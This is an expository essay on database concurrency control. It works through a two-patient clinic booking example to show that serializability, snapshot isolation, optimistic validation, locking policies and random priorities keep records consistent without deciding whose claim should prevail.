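# Why transactional consistency guarantees do not settle which conflicting claim should win

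## Transactions, conflicts and the people behind them

Concurrency control is the part of a database system that keeps simultaneous requests from corrupting the records they share. Banks, airlines and hospitals depend on it, and since the 1970s researchers have worked out exact definitions of what it guarantees. Those guarantees concern the state of the records. When two people request the same seat on a flight, or the same half hour of a doctor's time, a sound database gives it to at most one of them. The guarantee holds whichever person gets it, so it doesn't determine who should. People easily confuse keeping the records consistent with deciding who should win, because a single event in the computer often settles both.

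### One appointment, two requests

A clinic has one free appointment left, at 15:00. Two software assistants try to book it, one for Ana, who has an urgent referral from a doctor, and one for Ben, who is due for a routine check. Each assistant reads the clinic's record to see whether 15:00 is free, writes a booking, and asks the database to commit it (make it permanent). Ana's assistant starts first but is slow. Ben's starts 20 seconds later and takes only five seconds.

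| Second | Ana's assistant | Ben's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | begins, reads "free" | |
| 20 | | begins, reads "free" |
| 24 | | writes Ben's booking |
| 25 | | asks to commit |
| 30 | writes Ana's booking | |
| 40 | asks to commit | |

Both assistants read accurate data, since at second 20 Ana's assistant had written nothing yet and the appointment was still free. The problem comes from the gap between reading and writing, which real booking systems also have. Under GP Connect's *Book an appointment for a patient at an organisation*, a specification for booking across organisations in Britain's National Health Service, a program first searches for free slots and then books one in a separate request. HL7, the standards body behind the health-data format FHIR, warns implementers in *Resource Appointment* that a time that appears available does not guarantee a booking.

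With no protection, the result depends on how the clinic stores its bookings. Suppose 15:00 is a single row with a field for the holder's name. Ben's assistant puts Ben's name in the field at second 24. The change becomes permanent at second 25, and Ben receives a confirmation. Ana's assistant, still relying on what it read at second 0, puts Ana's name in the same field at second 30. That change becomes permanent at second 40, and Ana also receives a confirmation. Ana's name has now replaced Ben's, so Ben will arrive at 15:00 for a booking that no longer exists.

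Database researchers call this a lost update. Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, write such sequences in a shorthand where r, w and c stand for read, write and commit. If 1 marks Ana's steps, 2 marks Ben's, and x is the holder field, the clinic's minute looks like this:

r1[x = free]   r2[x = free]   w2[x = Ben]   c2   w1[x = Ana]   c1

In Berenson and colleagues' version, x is a number that starts at 100. One program adds 20 to it, then another adds 30 to the 100 it had read earlier, so x ends at 130 and the first program's addition is lost.

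Suppose instead that each booking is a new row that points to the slot, so neither assistant overwrites anything. Ben's row goes in at 24, Ana's at 30, and 15:00 is double-booked. Berenson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a rule limits a set of job tasks to a total of 8 hours. Two programs each read a total of 7 hours and add a 1-hour task, which brings the total to 9. Each program followed the rule according to the total it had read. Because they wrote different rows, a check that looks only for two writes to the same row misses the problem.

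Many systems do not stop one program from overwriting another's changes. One standard defence is the version-aware update, in which a program sends back the version number of the record it read, and the server rejects the write if the number has changed since. HL7 recommends this for servers that exchange health records but does not require it, because many existing systems lack it and their owners could not easily rebuild them. The fault has also reappeared in newer software. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking State Footprints*, describe a team of AI agents revising a program, where two agents edit the same test file and one silently overwrites the other's work, but the tests still pass.

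### What the technical terms mean

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a system treats as one unit, which takes effect completely or not at all. Ana's read at second 0 and write at second 30 make up one transaction, and Ben's read at 20 and write at 24 make up another. A transaction either commits, which makes its changes permanent, or aborts, in which case the system discards them and the record looks as though the transaction had never run. The assistants' actions at seconds 25 and 40 are therefore only requests to commit, which a database with some protection can refuse by aborting the transaction. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traces the idea to contract law, where two parties negotiate and then bind themselves with a signature or a handshake.

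Two transactions conflict when they touch the same item and at least one of them writes it. With a single holder field, the reads at 0 and 20 do not conflict, because neither changes the record. Ana's read conflicts with Ben's write, Ben's read with Ana's write, and the two writes with each other. Berenson and colleagues say an item can be a row, a whole table or a message in a queue, and they extend conflict to sets of records that fit a description, such as all bookings for 15:00. Under that broader definition, the double booking also involves a conflict, because each transaction found the set empty and then added a booking to it.

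Conflict in this sense concerns reads and writes, so Ana and Ben can be in conflict without having quarrelled or knowing that the other exists. Two people can also dispute a bill for months without causing a conflict in the database, as long as their programs never access the same record at the same time.

Isolation keeps concurrent transactions from interfering with one another. Between seconds 24 and 25, Ben's booking exists but is not yet permanent. If Ana's assistant could read it at that moment and Ben's transaction then aborted, Ana would have lost the appointment to a booking that never took effect. A database can prevent this by hiding uncommitted writes. Hiding them does not prevent the lost update, because Ben's transaction has already committed by the time Ana's assistant writes. Isolation comes in several strengths, and Berenson and colleagues show that one widely used level,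 READ COMMITTED, permits exactly the sequence in the clinic. The strongest level in the SQL standard, serializability, requires a result that the transactions could also have produced by running one at a time.

An integrity constraint is a condition that the records must satisfy before and after every transaction. Gray calls these conditions "consistency constraints", a term that covers both the values of records and the changes that programs may make to them. In the clinic, the constraint is that an appointment has at most one holder. The clinic chose this rule, which databases do not require. HL7's *Resource Slot*, for example, allows several appointments in one slot, as for a group session with five places, and includes a flag for slots that a clinic has overbooked.

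The constraint is also too weak to rule out the lost update. After second 40 the holder field contains one name, as the constraint requires, but Ben has a confirmation that does not match the record. A sound booking record therefore needs both at most one holder and a true answer to everyone who asked. GP Connect's specification covers the second requirement with an error message, "DUPLICATE_REJECTED", which the practice's system returns if another booking has taken the slot since the search.

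### Principals and their claims

Ana and Ben, unlike their assistants, have a stake in this conflict. They are the principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf a program or AI agent acts. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, a proposed protocol for coordinating AI agents, add that the agent is accountable to its principal. They call a setting multi-principal when two or more independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the agents of the others. If one secretary had sent both assistants, the secretary could call one of them off, but Ana cannot call off Ben's. Qian and colleagues observe that locks and message queues, the usual tools for putting competing actions in order, do not specify how a dispute should reach someone who can resolve it.

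The clinic is in a somewhat easier position than the two engineers in the leading example, whose agents rewrite the same files with no one above them to settle the conflict. The clinic owns the appointment and is entitled to decide who gets it, but at second 25 nobody there knows that a decision is needed.

The clinic would want to know each person's claim, meaning the reason that person should get the contested thing, such as need, entitlement, a promise or time spent waiting. Ana's claim is medical urgency. Ben's is that a check is due and that 15:00 was on offer. A claim is different from a request, and the two requests may look almost alike. Under GP Connect's specification, a booking must include the date and time it was created and must leave out the field for the clinical reason. Two free-text fields remain, of 100 and 500 characters, but booking programs must not use them to pass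 on a patient's clinical information. There may be good grounds for keeping medical detail out of an appointment diary, but the practice's computer still receives a precise time for each request and no coded reason for it. HL7's more general format has optional fields for both the reason and the priority of an appointment, so a clinic could in principle record Ana's and Ben's claims side by side.

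### Two questions about 15:00

The record is consistent if the appointment has at most one holder and each assistant gets a true answer. Who should hold the appointment is a very different question, as the possible outcomes show.

| Outcome | Is the record consistent? | Who holds 15:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's transaction commits, Ana's aborts | yes | Ben (routine check) |
| Ana's transaction commits, Ben's aborts | yes | Ana (urgent referral) |
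| Both abort | yes | nobody |
| Lost update | no, Ben has a false confirmation | Ana |
| Double booking | no | both |

Three outcomes are equally consistent, including the one in which the appointment goes unused, while the lost update is inconsistent. But anyone who believes that urgent need should come first will think that the lost update gives the appointment to the right patient, though only because of a bug, and that a faultless run in which Ben's transaction commits gives it to the wrong one. We therefore can't tell from an outcome's consistency whether the right patient got the appointment.

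A clinic can write claims into its database constraints. HL7's description of slots mentions times reserved for particular uses, such as walk-in patients, with business rules that admit only eligible bookings. Had the clinic reserved 15:00 for urgent referrals, Ben's transaction would have aborted at second 25 and Ana's could have gone through. But somebody at the clinic would have decided in advance which claim should win, and the database would have enforced that decision. The rule would not settle the conflict if Ben also had an urgent referral.

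People confuse the two questions partly because, for many transactions, the second one never comes up. In the example where x starts at 100, the database can abort one of the two additions and run it again, and x will still come to 150, whichever addition goes first. The abort only causes a short delay, so a designer can let either transaction win without being unfair to anyone. But there is only one appointment at 15:00. When Ana's assistant tries again after an abort, it will find the slot marked "busy", so the abort denies Ana the appointment rather than delaying it.

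The transaction that succeeded is also hard to reverse. Gray counts commitment, like dispensing cash, among the "real" actions that no system can undo. Only a further, compensating transaction can alter its effects, and one of Gray's examples is cancelling a reservation. The clinic could cancel Ben's booking to make room for Ana, but by then Ben has a confirmation and perhaps an afternoon off work. Mraz and colleagues describe scheduling as an activity whose effects are immediately visible and often irreversible, unlike programming, where developers can stage a change and roll it back. Some booking systems also give users no chance to reconsider before the commit. A draft guide to GP Connect's patient-facing service rules out provisionally holding a slot, because of the technical complexity, and tells users to book and then cancel if necessary. HL7's format includes a "busy-tentative" status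 for slots, so this is a design choice.

If the database accepts Ben's request at second 25, that one operation both makes his booking a permanent part of the record and decides between him and Ana. Gray compares the protocol by which several computers commit a transaction together to a wedding, but the protocol leaves out the minister's first question, which is whether anyone objects. A coordinator asks only the participants in the transaction whether they are ready to commit, and Ana is not a participant in Ben's booking. A check for conflicts may take her assistant's reads and writes into account, but not the referral, which is neither a read nor a write.

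## What serializability promises

Serializability rules out both the lost update and the double booking at the clinic. According to *Transaction Isolation*, a page in the PostgreSQL database manual, the SQL standard defines it as a guarantee that concurrent transactions have the same effect as running them one at a time in some order. Because any order is acceptable, the guarantee doesn't determine whether Ana or Ben gets the appointment.

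### One order out of many

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, give the definition in symbols. They write D for the set of all states the database could be in. A transaction is then a function T: D → D, which takes the state it finds and returns the state it leaves behind. Suppose that transactions T1, T2, …, Tn run concurrently. The execution is correct if some permutation π of the numbers 1 to n exists such that

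final state = Tπ(n) ∘ … ∘ Tπ(2) ∘ Tπ(1) (initial state)

The small circle means that each function applies to the result of the one on its right. A permutation is an ordering. An execution is correct if running the same transactions one at a time, in some order, would produce the same final state.

Programmers can check that each transaction, run alone, preserves the integrity constraints, without examining how the steps of different transactions might interleave. If the initial state satisfies the constraints, so does the state after Tπ(1) and after each later transaction. This argument works for every π, so the constraints hold whichever order the execution matches. In *The Case for Determinism in Database Systems*, Thomson and Abadi (2010) comment on the usual wording of the guarantee: "The key modifier here is some." Ten transactions have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an execution that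 matches any one of them is serializable.

Ana and Ben have only two. Let the state consist of the holder of 15:00 and the answer each assistant has received. Each assistant's program reads the holder field. If the field is free, the program writes its principal's name and reports "yes". Otherwise, it reports "no".

| Execution | Holder | Answer to Ana | Answer to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's transaction, then Ben's | Ana | yes | no |
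| Ben's transaction, then Ana's | Ben | no | yes |
| Lost update | Ana | yes | yes |

Both serial orders leave one holder and two true answers, so both meet the clinic's constraint, but they give the appointment to different people. A database that produces either result fully satisfies serializability. The lost update matches neither order, so no suitable π exists.

This works only if the state includes the two answers. In the holder column alone, the lost update looks the same as Ana going first. Kung and Robinson avoid this problem by treating the return of a query's result as a kind of write. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on AI agents that work on shared files and servers, achieves the same effect with two requirements. The final state must match some serial order of the agents, and each agent must have read what it would have read at its place in that order. Ben's assistant read "free" at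 second 20, but it would have read "Ana" if Ana had gone first.

Early work on serializability already recognized that it allows any serial order. In *The Notions of Consistency and Predicate Locks in a Database System*, Eswaran, Gray and colleagues (1976) call a schedule consistent if it is equivalent to a serial one, and they use airline seat requests as an example. No consistent schedule sells a seat twice or turns anyone away while a seat is free, but two consistent schedules may assign the seats differently. They conclude that consistency is a weaker property than determinacy. When two passengers request the last seat, both outcomes are consistent, even though only one of the passengers can fly.

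Designers had a practical reason to leave the order open. Thomson and Abadi describe three transactions. The first has locked a record that the second needs, and the second will use a record that the third needs. If the first stalls, all three must wait under a fixed order, but the third can go ahead if any order is allowed. In their experiment, one transaction locked 10 records out of a million and stalled for a second. A system bound to a predetermined order clogged quickly, while a conventional one slowed more gradually.

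Serializability allows any serial order, so the order a system produces depends on thread scheduling, memory management, network delays and hardware faults. Two servers with the same software, starting data and requests can end in different states, so one copy of the clinic's database could book Ana and another Ben. Thomson and Abadi favour a predetermined order for short transactions, which seldom stall, because all copies then agree. Every copy at the clinic would then book the same person, but another rule would still have to decide whether Ana's or Ben's request goes first.

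Papadimitriou (1979), in *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, offers a deeper justification. A database should model part of the world, and transactions stand for instantaneous changes in it. Such changes happen one after another, so the records should look as though the users took turns. This is a good reason to require a serial order, and it would also be a reason to require the order in which the changes really happened. Ordinary serializability does not require that. Only strict serializability makes the order match real time, and only for transactions that do not overlap.

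### The precedence graph

Trying every permutation is impractical for more than a few transactions. Database theorists instead use a graph, which Berenson and colleagues call a dependency graph and most textbooks call a precedence graph. It has one node for each committed transaction and an arrow from one transaction to another if an operation of the first conflicts with a later operation of the second.

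In the lost update, Ana's read at second 0 comes before Ben's write at second 24, which gives an arrow from Ana to Ben. Ben's read at second 20 comes before Ana's write at second 30, which gives an arrow from Ben to Ana. The arrows form a cycle, so no serial order fits, because Ana's transaction would have to come both before and after Ben's.

In general, a history has an equivalent serial order, with all conflicts in the same sequence, if and only if its graph has no cycle. *The Serializability Theorem*, a set of University of Washington course notes, gives a short proof. If the graph has no cycle, the transactions can be ordered so that every arrow points forward. Running them in that order keeps each pair of conflicting operations in its original sequence, so the two histories are equivalent. Conversely, if an equivalent serial order exists, every arrow must point forward in it. The graph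 then has no cycle, because a cycle would put some transaction before itself.

Suppose the database aborts Ana's transaction at second 40 and her assistant tries again. This time it reads "Ben" and gives up. The graph has one arrow, from Ben to Ana, because Ben's write came before Ana's new read. If Ana's transaction had committed first, the arrow would have run from Ana to Ben. Neither graph has a cycle, so both histories are serializable.

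The arrow's direction depends only on the times of the operations. Reversing every arrow in a graph without cycles creates no cycles, and neither does swapping the names on the nodes. The test therefore gives the same result for a history in which Ben wins and for its mirror image in which Ana wins, regardless of who has the urgent referral. The graph records the order that occurred and contains nothing that could make that order right or wrong.

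It can leave part of the order undetermined. If a third patient, Cleo, books 16:00 during the same minute, her node has no arrows, so her transaction can come first, last or between the other two, and the records come out the same.

The graph test is stricter than Kung and Robinson's definition, since some histories with a cycle still end in a state that a serial order would have produced. Papadimitriou proved that recognising every serializable history, with equivalence judged by results, is NP-complete, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. The difficulty arises when one transaction reads a value that another wrote and a third writes the same item. The third must come either before the writer or after the reader, and a long history can contain many such choices. The precedence graph avoids them by keeping the writes in the order they happened. This is a sensible way to make the test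 practical to compute, but it is another point at which the test relies on the order of events without any argument for doing so.

### What a scheduler can do without knowing what the data mean

*An Optimality Theory of Concurrency Control for Databases* (Kung and Papadimitriou, 1979) helps explain why the field settled on serializability, even though it allows any serial order, whatever the result. The paper considers a scheduler, the part of the system that receives the steps of different transactions and decides when each may run. It proves that a scheduler with little information about the transactions cannot safely use a more permissive criterion.

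They divide a set of transactions into three layers. The syntax lists each transaction's steps and the items each step touches. The semantics specify what each step computes. The integrity constraints define which database states are acceptable. Their basic assumption is that every transaction, run alone, takes one acceptable state to another.

A schedule is an ordering of all the transactions' steps that keeps each transaction's own steps in sequence. If Ana's and Ben's transactions each consist of a read and a write, there are six schedules. Two are serial, and in the other four both reads come before either write, so one booking overwrites the other. Kung and Papadimitriou write H for the set of all schedules and C(T) for the correct ones, which preserve the constraints of the transaction system T.

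The scheduler is a function S from H to C(T) that takes the order in which steps arrive and returns a correct order in which to run them. If S(h) = h, the steps run in the order they arrived and no step has to wait. These schedules form the fixpoint set, P, which Kung and Papadimitriou use to measure performance. A larger P means less waiting. If all arrival orders are equally likely, the chance that no step has to wait is the size of P divided by the size of H.

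They also need a way to express ignorance. A level of information is a set I of transaction systems that the scheduler cannot tell apart, with the real one, T, among them. Complete information means that I contains only T. Theorem 1 then sets a limit on every correct scheduler:

P ⊆ ⋂ C(T′), taken over all T′ in I

The scheduler may let a schedule through unchanged only if that schedule is correct for every system it might be handling. To prove this, suppose the scheduler passes h even though h is incorrect for some T′ in I. An adversary can then supply T′ and send its steps in the order h. The scheduler cannot distinguish T′ from T, so it lets h run and may leave the database in an unacceptable state, which contradicts the assumption that the scheduler is correct. The best scheduler for a given I is therefore one whose P equals the intersection. Giving the scheduler more information makes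 I smaller, which can make P larger and reduce waiting.

At the lowest level, the scheduler has only the number of steps in each transaction. By Theorem 2, it can do no better than run whole transactions one after another. To prove this, suppose the scheduler allows a step of T2 between two steps of T1. The adversary chooses the constraint x = 0, lets T1 add 1 to x and later subtract 1, and lets T2 double x. Each transaction preserves the constraint when run alone. Interleaved, they take x from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 1, which violates the constraint.

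Theorem 3 adds complete syntactic information, which means the scheduler has the name of every item each step touches but no information about what the step does to it. The best possible P is then the set of all serializable schedules. To prove this, Kung and Papadimitriou replace each value with a string that spells out its history. If steps f and then g change x, its new value is the string g(f(x)). A schedule is serializable if it produces the same strings as some serial schedule. By a theorem of the logician Jacques Herbrand, two schedules that agree on these strings agree on the results whatever f and g compute. Every serializable schedule is therefore as safe as the serial one it matches.

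The other half of the proof deals with a schedule h that matches no serial one. The adversary builds a system with the same syntax, in which the values are the strings themselves. A state is acceptable if it can be reached from the initial state by running whole transactions one after another. Each transaction run alone takes an acceptable state to another acceptable state, but h ends in an unacceptable one. Since the scheduler cannot rule out such a system, it must not allow h.

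Suppose that Ana wants the clinic's 15:00 slot and Ben wants the 16:00 slot. A scheduler that has only the number of steps must allow for a conflict, so it can pass only two of the six schedules unchanged. If it also has the names of the slots, it can pass all six. If Ana and Ben both want 15:00, the names make no difference, and it can still pass only two.

These proofs use constraints that no real business would adopt. They establish a worst case, in which the scheduler has to be safe for every system it cannot rule out. A general-purpose database is in nearly the same position, because its makers sell the same product to clinics, banks and warehouses. Kung and Papadimitriou observe that users can easily declare which files they will open, while the constraints are often only implicit. Eswaran and colleagues thought that a complete list of the assertions about a system would be as large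 as the system itself.

Serializability suits a scheduler in this position because it protects even constraints that nobody has written down, as long as each program preserves them when it runs alone. It does not favor Ana or Ben because it must be safe whatever x means, so it cannot rely on x being a doctor's appointment.

### More information, but still no claims

In Kung and Papadimitriou's next results, a better-informed scheduler comes no closer to judging who should win. This scheduler also has the semantics, but not the constraints. In their example, T1 adds 1 to x and then doubles it, while T2 adds 1. If T2 runs between the two steps of T1, the result is 2(x + 2), the same as if T2 had run before the whole of T1. The strings differ, so the schedule isn't serializable in the syntactic sense, but a scheduler that has the arithmetic can safely allow it.

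The best P at this level is the set of weakly serializable schedules (Theorem 4). From any starting state, such a schedule must end in a state that could also be reached by running whole transactions one at a time, with some possibly repeated or left out. If the holder field is the only item in the model, the lost update at the clinic is weakly serializable because Ben's transaction can be left out. The schedule ends with Ana's name in the field, as it would if Ben had never asked. Ben's false confirmation counts against the schedule only if the model includes the answers.

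With complete information, including the constraints, the best P is C(T), the set of all schedules that preserve consistency. Suppose again that the state includes the answers, so that only the two serial schedules for 15:00 are correct. The best scheduler passes both unchanged, so Ana or Ben gets the appointment depending on whose steps arrive first.

A scheduler that always moves an urgent referral to the front is still correct in Kung and Papadimitriou's sense, because every schedule it produces lies in C(T). But it turns the schedule in which Ben comes first into the one in which Ana does, so its fixpoint set shrinks from two schedules to one and it counts as the worse scheduler. That ranking reflects the delay to Ben's steps but not the benefit to Ana. The theorems therefore neither forbid an allocation rule nor support the idea that arrival order is fair. They concern delay and integrity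 constraints, and a fully informed scheduler in this model checks that the final state is consistent, not whether the holder was entitled to the slot.

### Entitlements as integrity constraints

An obvious reply is that the clinic could write its patients' entitlements into the constraints, so that a check for consistency would also be a check for entitlement. In Kung and Papadimitriou's model, the constraints can be any set of states. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) similarly defines an invariant as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each state of the database. Neither definition limits constraints to technical matters.

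The reply works for a hard eligibility rule, such as reserving 15:00 for urgent referrals, provided that the database contains the referrals. Ben's program must then refuse to book the slot for Ben, since the theory requires each transaction to respect the constraints when it runs alone. Ana gets the slot even if Ben's transaction goes first, because his leaves it free, so it no longer matters which serial order the database matches. This works because the clinic can establish each patient's eligibility without looking at anyone else's, and because only one eligible patient asked.

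The rule no longer settles the matter once Ben has an urgent referral too, because a constraint rules out unacceptable states but does not rank the acceptable ones. Bailis and colleagues discuss a payroll system in which two servers each create an employee with the number 5, Stan on one and Mary on the other. Each server's records are valid, but merging them breaks the rule that employee numbers are unique. They prove that servers must coordinate whenever separately valid changes can merge into an invalid state, so that only one of the changes commits. Stan or Mary therefore needs another number, but neither the rule nor the proof determines which of them should get it.

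That is good enough for employee numbers. Bailis and colleagues call it acceptable non-determinism when any outcome will do as long as everyone agrees on it. Their analysis takes as given whether an urgent appointment belongs in that category, which is a question about patients.

Newer proposals for AI agents add checks but do not close this gap. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) extends serializability to the evidence, policy and authority behind an agent's action. One requirement is that the policy the agent consulted must still be in force when its work commits. That would stop an assistant from booking under an eligibility rule that the clinic had since changed. But the definition still requires only that some total order exist, and two assistants with valid referrals and current policies could satisfy it in either order. Mraz and colleagues discuss a method in which agents repair the effects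 of a conflict and accept the result if it satisfies the application's invariants. A repair that gave the slot to either Ana or Ben would pass.

A clinic could write a comparative constraint requiring the slot's holder to be the most urgent of all the patients who have requested it. The database would then have to store requests and degrees of urgency as well as bookings. Suppose Ana's need is more urgent than Ben's. Ben's booking commits at second 25, and the state is valid because the database does not yet contain a request from Ana. When her request arrives, recording it would make the state invalid, since a less urgent patient now holds the slot. A database normally enforces a constraint by refusing the transaction that would break it, so it would refuse Ana's, even though the constraint was meant to give her priority.

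The clinic can fix this by letting Ana's program displace Ben, which cancels a confirmed booking, or by waiting for all the requests before deciding. With either fix, both serial orders can lead to the same holder. But the clinic has then adopted an allocation rule that the more urgent request wins, and it needs another rule if Ana's and Ben's requests are equally urgent.

Some fair procedures cannot be expressed as constraints on the final state. If the clinic draws lots between two equally urgent patients, either may properly get the appointment, and the draw is fair because both had an equal chance beforehand. A booking record with Ben's name looks the same whether he won an honest draw or the receptionist did him a favour. The clinic could store the result of the draw and require the booking to match it, but that constraint would also enforce the result of a rigged draw.

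Bailis and colleagues warn that their method protects only the invariants that programmers specify, and they advise anyone unsure of the list to use serializable transactions instead. This is sound advice for ordinary integrity constraints, because serial execution preserves any constraint that each program preserves when run alone. But it does not protect a claim that the programs do not check. If Ben's program runs alone while Ana's more urgent request is already waiting in the database, it will still find 15:00 free and book it for Ben.

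## How databases choose which transaction wins

Serializability allows any serial order, but the database still has to produce one. When Ana's and Ben's transactions conflict, the database's conflict-resolution policy determines which one waits or aborts. *Two Phase Locking*, a textbook chapter, describes three options for a scheduler when an operation arrives: run it at once, delay it, or reject it and abort the transaction. Aggressive schedulers seldom delay operations, so they have to reject more later, while conservative schedulers delay operations to avoid rejecting them. The chapter compares the two styles by performance. Aggressive scheduling tends to do better when conflicts are rare, and conservative scheduling when they are common.

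At the clinic, who gets the appointment depends on the policy. As before, Ana's assistant reads at second 0, writes at 30 and asks to commit at 40, while Ben's reads at 20, writes at 24 and asks to commit at 25. Unless stated otherwise, the 15:00 appointment is a single row with a field for the holder's name.

### Checking for conflicts at the end

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began, so nobody has to wait in order to read. Berenson and colleagues define it with a rule called first-committer-wins. Each transaction has a start time and a commit time. If W(T) is the set of items that transaction T writes, then T may commit only if

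W(T) ∩ W(T′) = ∅ for every T′ with start(T) < commit(T′) < commit(T)

Transaction T can commit as long as no other transaction that wrote one of the same items committed while T was running. Ben's transaction runs from second 20 to second 25, and nobody else commits in that time, so it commits. Ana's transaction runs from second 0 to second 40. It aborts because Ben's committed during that time and both wrote the holder field. Ana started 20 seconds before Ben, but to win she would have had to commit before second 25.

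Real systems often apply the rule earlier than its definition suggests. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, observe that most implementations stop a transaction from modifying an item once a concurrent transaction has modified it. With the clinic's timings, Ben still wins. But suppose Ana's assistant had written at second 22 and still committed at 40. Under the rule as defined, Ben would get the appointment because he commits first. Under the common implementation, which also provides snapshot isolation, Ana would get it because her write at 22 blocks Ben's at 24.

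Optimistic concurrency control also leaves its check until the end, but it compares different sets. In Kung and Robinson's method, a transaction first goes through a read phase, in which it reads freely and makes its changes on private copies. A validation phase then checks for conflicts. If the check succeeds, a write phase makes the changes public, and otherwise the transaction starts again. In the simplest version, with R(T) for the set of items that T reads, the test is

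R(T) ∩ W(T′) = ∅ for every T′ that committed after T began

The system numbers successful transactions in order and uses a counter to track which ones to check. Suppose the counter is at 0 when Ana's assistant begins. It is still at 0 when Ben's assistant finishes its read phase at second 25, so the system has no writes to compare with its reads, and Ben's transaction becomes number 1. At second 40 the system compares Ana's reads with the writes of transaction 1. Ana's assistant read the holder field and Ben's wrote it, so Ana's transaction fails validation and Ben keeps the appointment.

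Kung and Robinson considered assigning the numbers at the start of the read phase instead. Ana's transaction would then be number 1 and Ben's number 2, and a valid result would have to match that order. Ben's transaction would be ready at second 25, but the system could not validate it without the complete list of Ana's writes, which would not exist until second 40. Ana's transaction would commit because it would have no lower-numbered transaction to check against. Ben's, after waiting 15 seconds, would fail because it had read a field that Ana's changed.

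They rejected this design largely because of the wait. An optimistic method should validate a transaction immediately if it can, "in order to improve response time". That is a sensible engineering reason, and it would be just as sensible if Ben had the urgent referral. But assigning numbers at the end of the read phase instead of the start gives the appointment to Ben rather than Ana.

### Locks, deadlocks and age

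Locks prevent conflicts by making transactions wait. Suppose the clinic's database requires a transaction to hold an exclusive lock on the slot, which only one transaction can hold at a time, before reading it. Ana's assistant takes the lock at second 0 and keeps it until it commits at second 40. Ben's assistant asks for the lock at second 20, waits 20 seconds and then reads "Ana" in the slot. Kung and Robinson point out that locking orders transactions by when they first access each item, whereas their own method orders them by transaction number. Ana's assistant was the first to access the slot, though Ben's was the first to finish under their method.

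Exclusive locks slow a system down when most transactions only read, so many systems let several transactions hold a read lock on the same item. A write lock still excludes everyone else. At the clinic, Ana's assistant takes a read lock at second 0 and Ben's takes one at 20. At 24, Ben's assistant needs a write lock and must wait for Ana's to release its read lock. At 30, Ana's assistant needs a write lock and must wait for Ben's to release its read lock. Neither can continue, so they are deadlocked. *Two Phase Locking* notes that this often happens when a transaction scans many items for particular values and then updates some of them. A program that searches a diary for a free appointment works this way.

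The database must then abort one of the transactions, known as the victim. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list possible criteria for choosing it, including a transaction's age, its progress, the number of items it has locked and the number of times it has already restarted. Ana's and Ben's transactions have each completed one read and locked one item, and neither has restarted. Of these criteria, they differ only in age, and a designer could choose to abort either the older or the younger.

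Two common policies use age to prevent deadlocks from forming. Each transaction receives a timestamp before it runs, and an earlier timestamp gives it a higher priority. Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Polaris*, describe both:

- Under wound-wait, an older transaction that needs a lock aborts a younger holder, while a younger transaction waits for an older holder.
- Under wait-die, an older transaction waits for a younger holder, while a younger transaction that needs an older one's lock aborts.

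If the clinic's database uses read locks, Ana gets the appointment under both wound-wait and wait-die. Under wound-wait, Ben's transaction has to wait at second 24. At second 30, Ana's transaction needs the write lock, aborts Ben's and commits. Under wait-die, Ben's transaction aborts at second 24, when it requests the write lock.

However, the two policies can produce different winners. Suppose every transaction takes an exclusive lock at its first read. Ana's transaction begins at second 0 but does not read the slot until second 22, and Ben's has held the lock since second 20. Wound-wait aborts Ben's transaction because Ana's is older, and Ana gets the appointment. Wait-die makes Ana's transaction wait, so Ben's commits at second 25. Ana's assistant then reads "Ben" in the slot, and Ana loses the appointment.

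Ye and colleagues also describe No-Wait, a simpler policy in which a transaction aborts itself whenever it cannot get a lock. Ben's transaction aborts at 24, and if his assistant gives up, Ana wins. If his assistant retries immediately, the transaction reads at 24, aborts again at 28 and reads a third time. It then holds a read lock when Ana's assistant tries to write at 30, so Ana's transaction aborts instead. The result now depends on how quickly each assistant retries, which the programmer may have decided without thinking about appointments.

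A single setting in the Spanner database can reverse which transaction wins. Google Cloud's manual page *Concurrency control* describes two ways to run serializable transactions in Spanner. The default uses locks and wound-wait. Ana's and Ben's assistants both take read locks, and Spanner requests the write locks at commit. Ben's request at 25 waits for Ana's older transaction, which aborts Ben's at 40 and commits. In the optimistic mode, reads take no locks and Spanner validates them at commit. Ben's transaction commits at 25, and Ana's fails at 40 because the slot has changed since her assistant read it. A programmer can select the mode for a whole client program or for one transaction. Google Cloud's advice on choosing a mode concerns delay, contention and the overhead of retries.

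### Random priorities

YugabyteDB, a distributed database, offers a policy called Fail-on-Conflict that chooses the winner almost at random. According to Yugabyte's *Concurrency control*, each transaction normally receives a random priority. A transaction that runs into a conflict aborts its rivals if its priority is higher than all of theirs. Otherwise, including in a tie, it aborts itself.

The priority draw matters to Ana and Ben only if the database counts their operations as conflicting. Yugabyte's *Transaction isolation levels* specifies that serializable transactions lock the values they read. Ana's read lock from second 0 is therefore still in place when Ben's assistant tries to write at second 24, and the priorities determine which transaction proceeds. If both priorities are drawn from the same range, each person has an even chance of winning.

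Under snapshot isolation, YugabyteDB does not lock values that a transaction only reads. Ben's assistant writes at 24 and commits at 25, before Ana's has written anything, so the system never compares their priorities. When Ana's assistant tries to write at 30, Ben's change is already permanent and more recent than Ana's snapshot, so Ana's transaction fails even if it drew the highest possible priority.

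The draw also has exceptions. According to Yugabyte's *Transaction priorities*, a transaction whose first statement explicitly locks a row goes into a high-priority group. A transaction in that group can abort any ordinary transaction, even if it drew 0.1 and the ordinary one drew 0.9. If Ana's programmer began with an explicit lock and Ben's with a plain read, Ana's transaction would win every comparison with Ben's.

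Programmers can also weight the draw in one transaction's favor by choosing upper and lower bounds for the random numbers. If Ana's priority is drawn evenly between 0.5 and 1 and Ben's between 0 and 1, Ana wins three comparisons in four on average.

Speed helps even here, because a fast program can draw several random numbers while a slow one still relies on its first. Suppose Ben's assistant restarts immediately after every abort, as a new transaction with a new random number. If it loses at second 24, it can try to write again at 28. Ana's transaction has to beat both numbers, which happens one time in three, and Ben's assistant may make further attempts before second 40.

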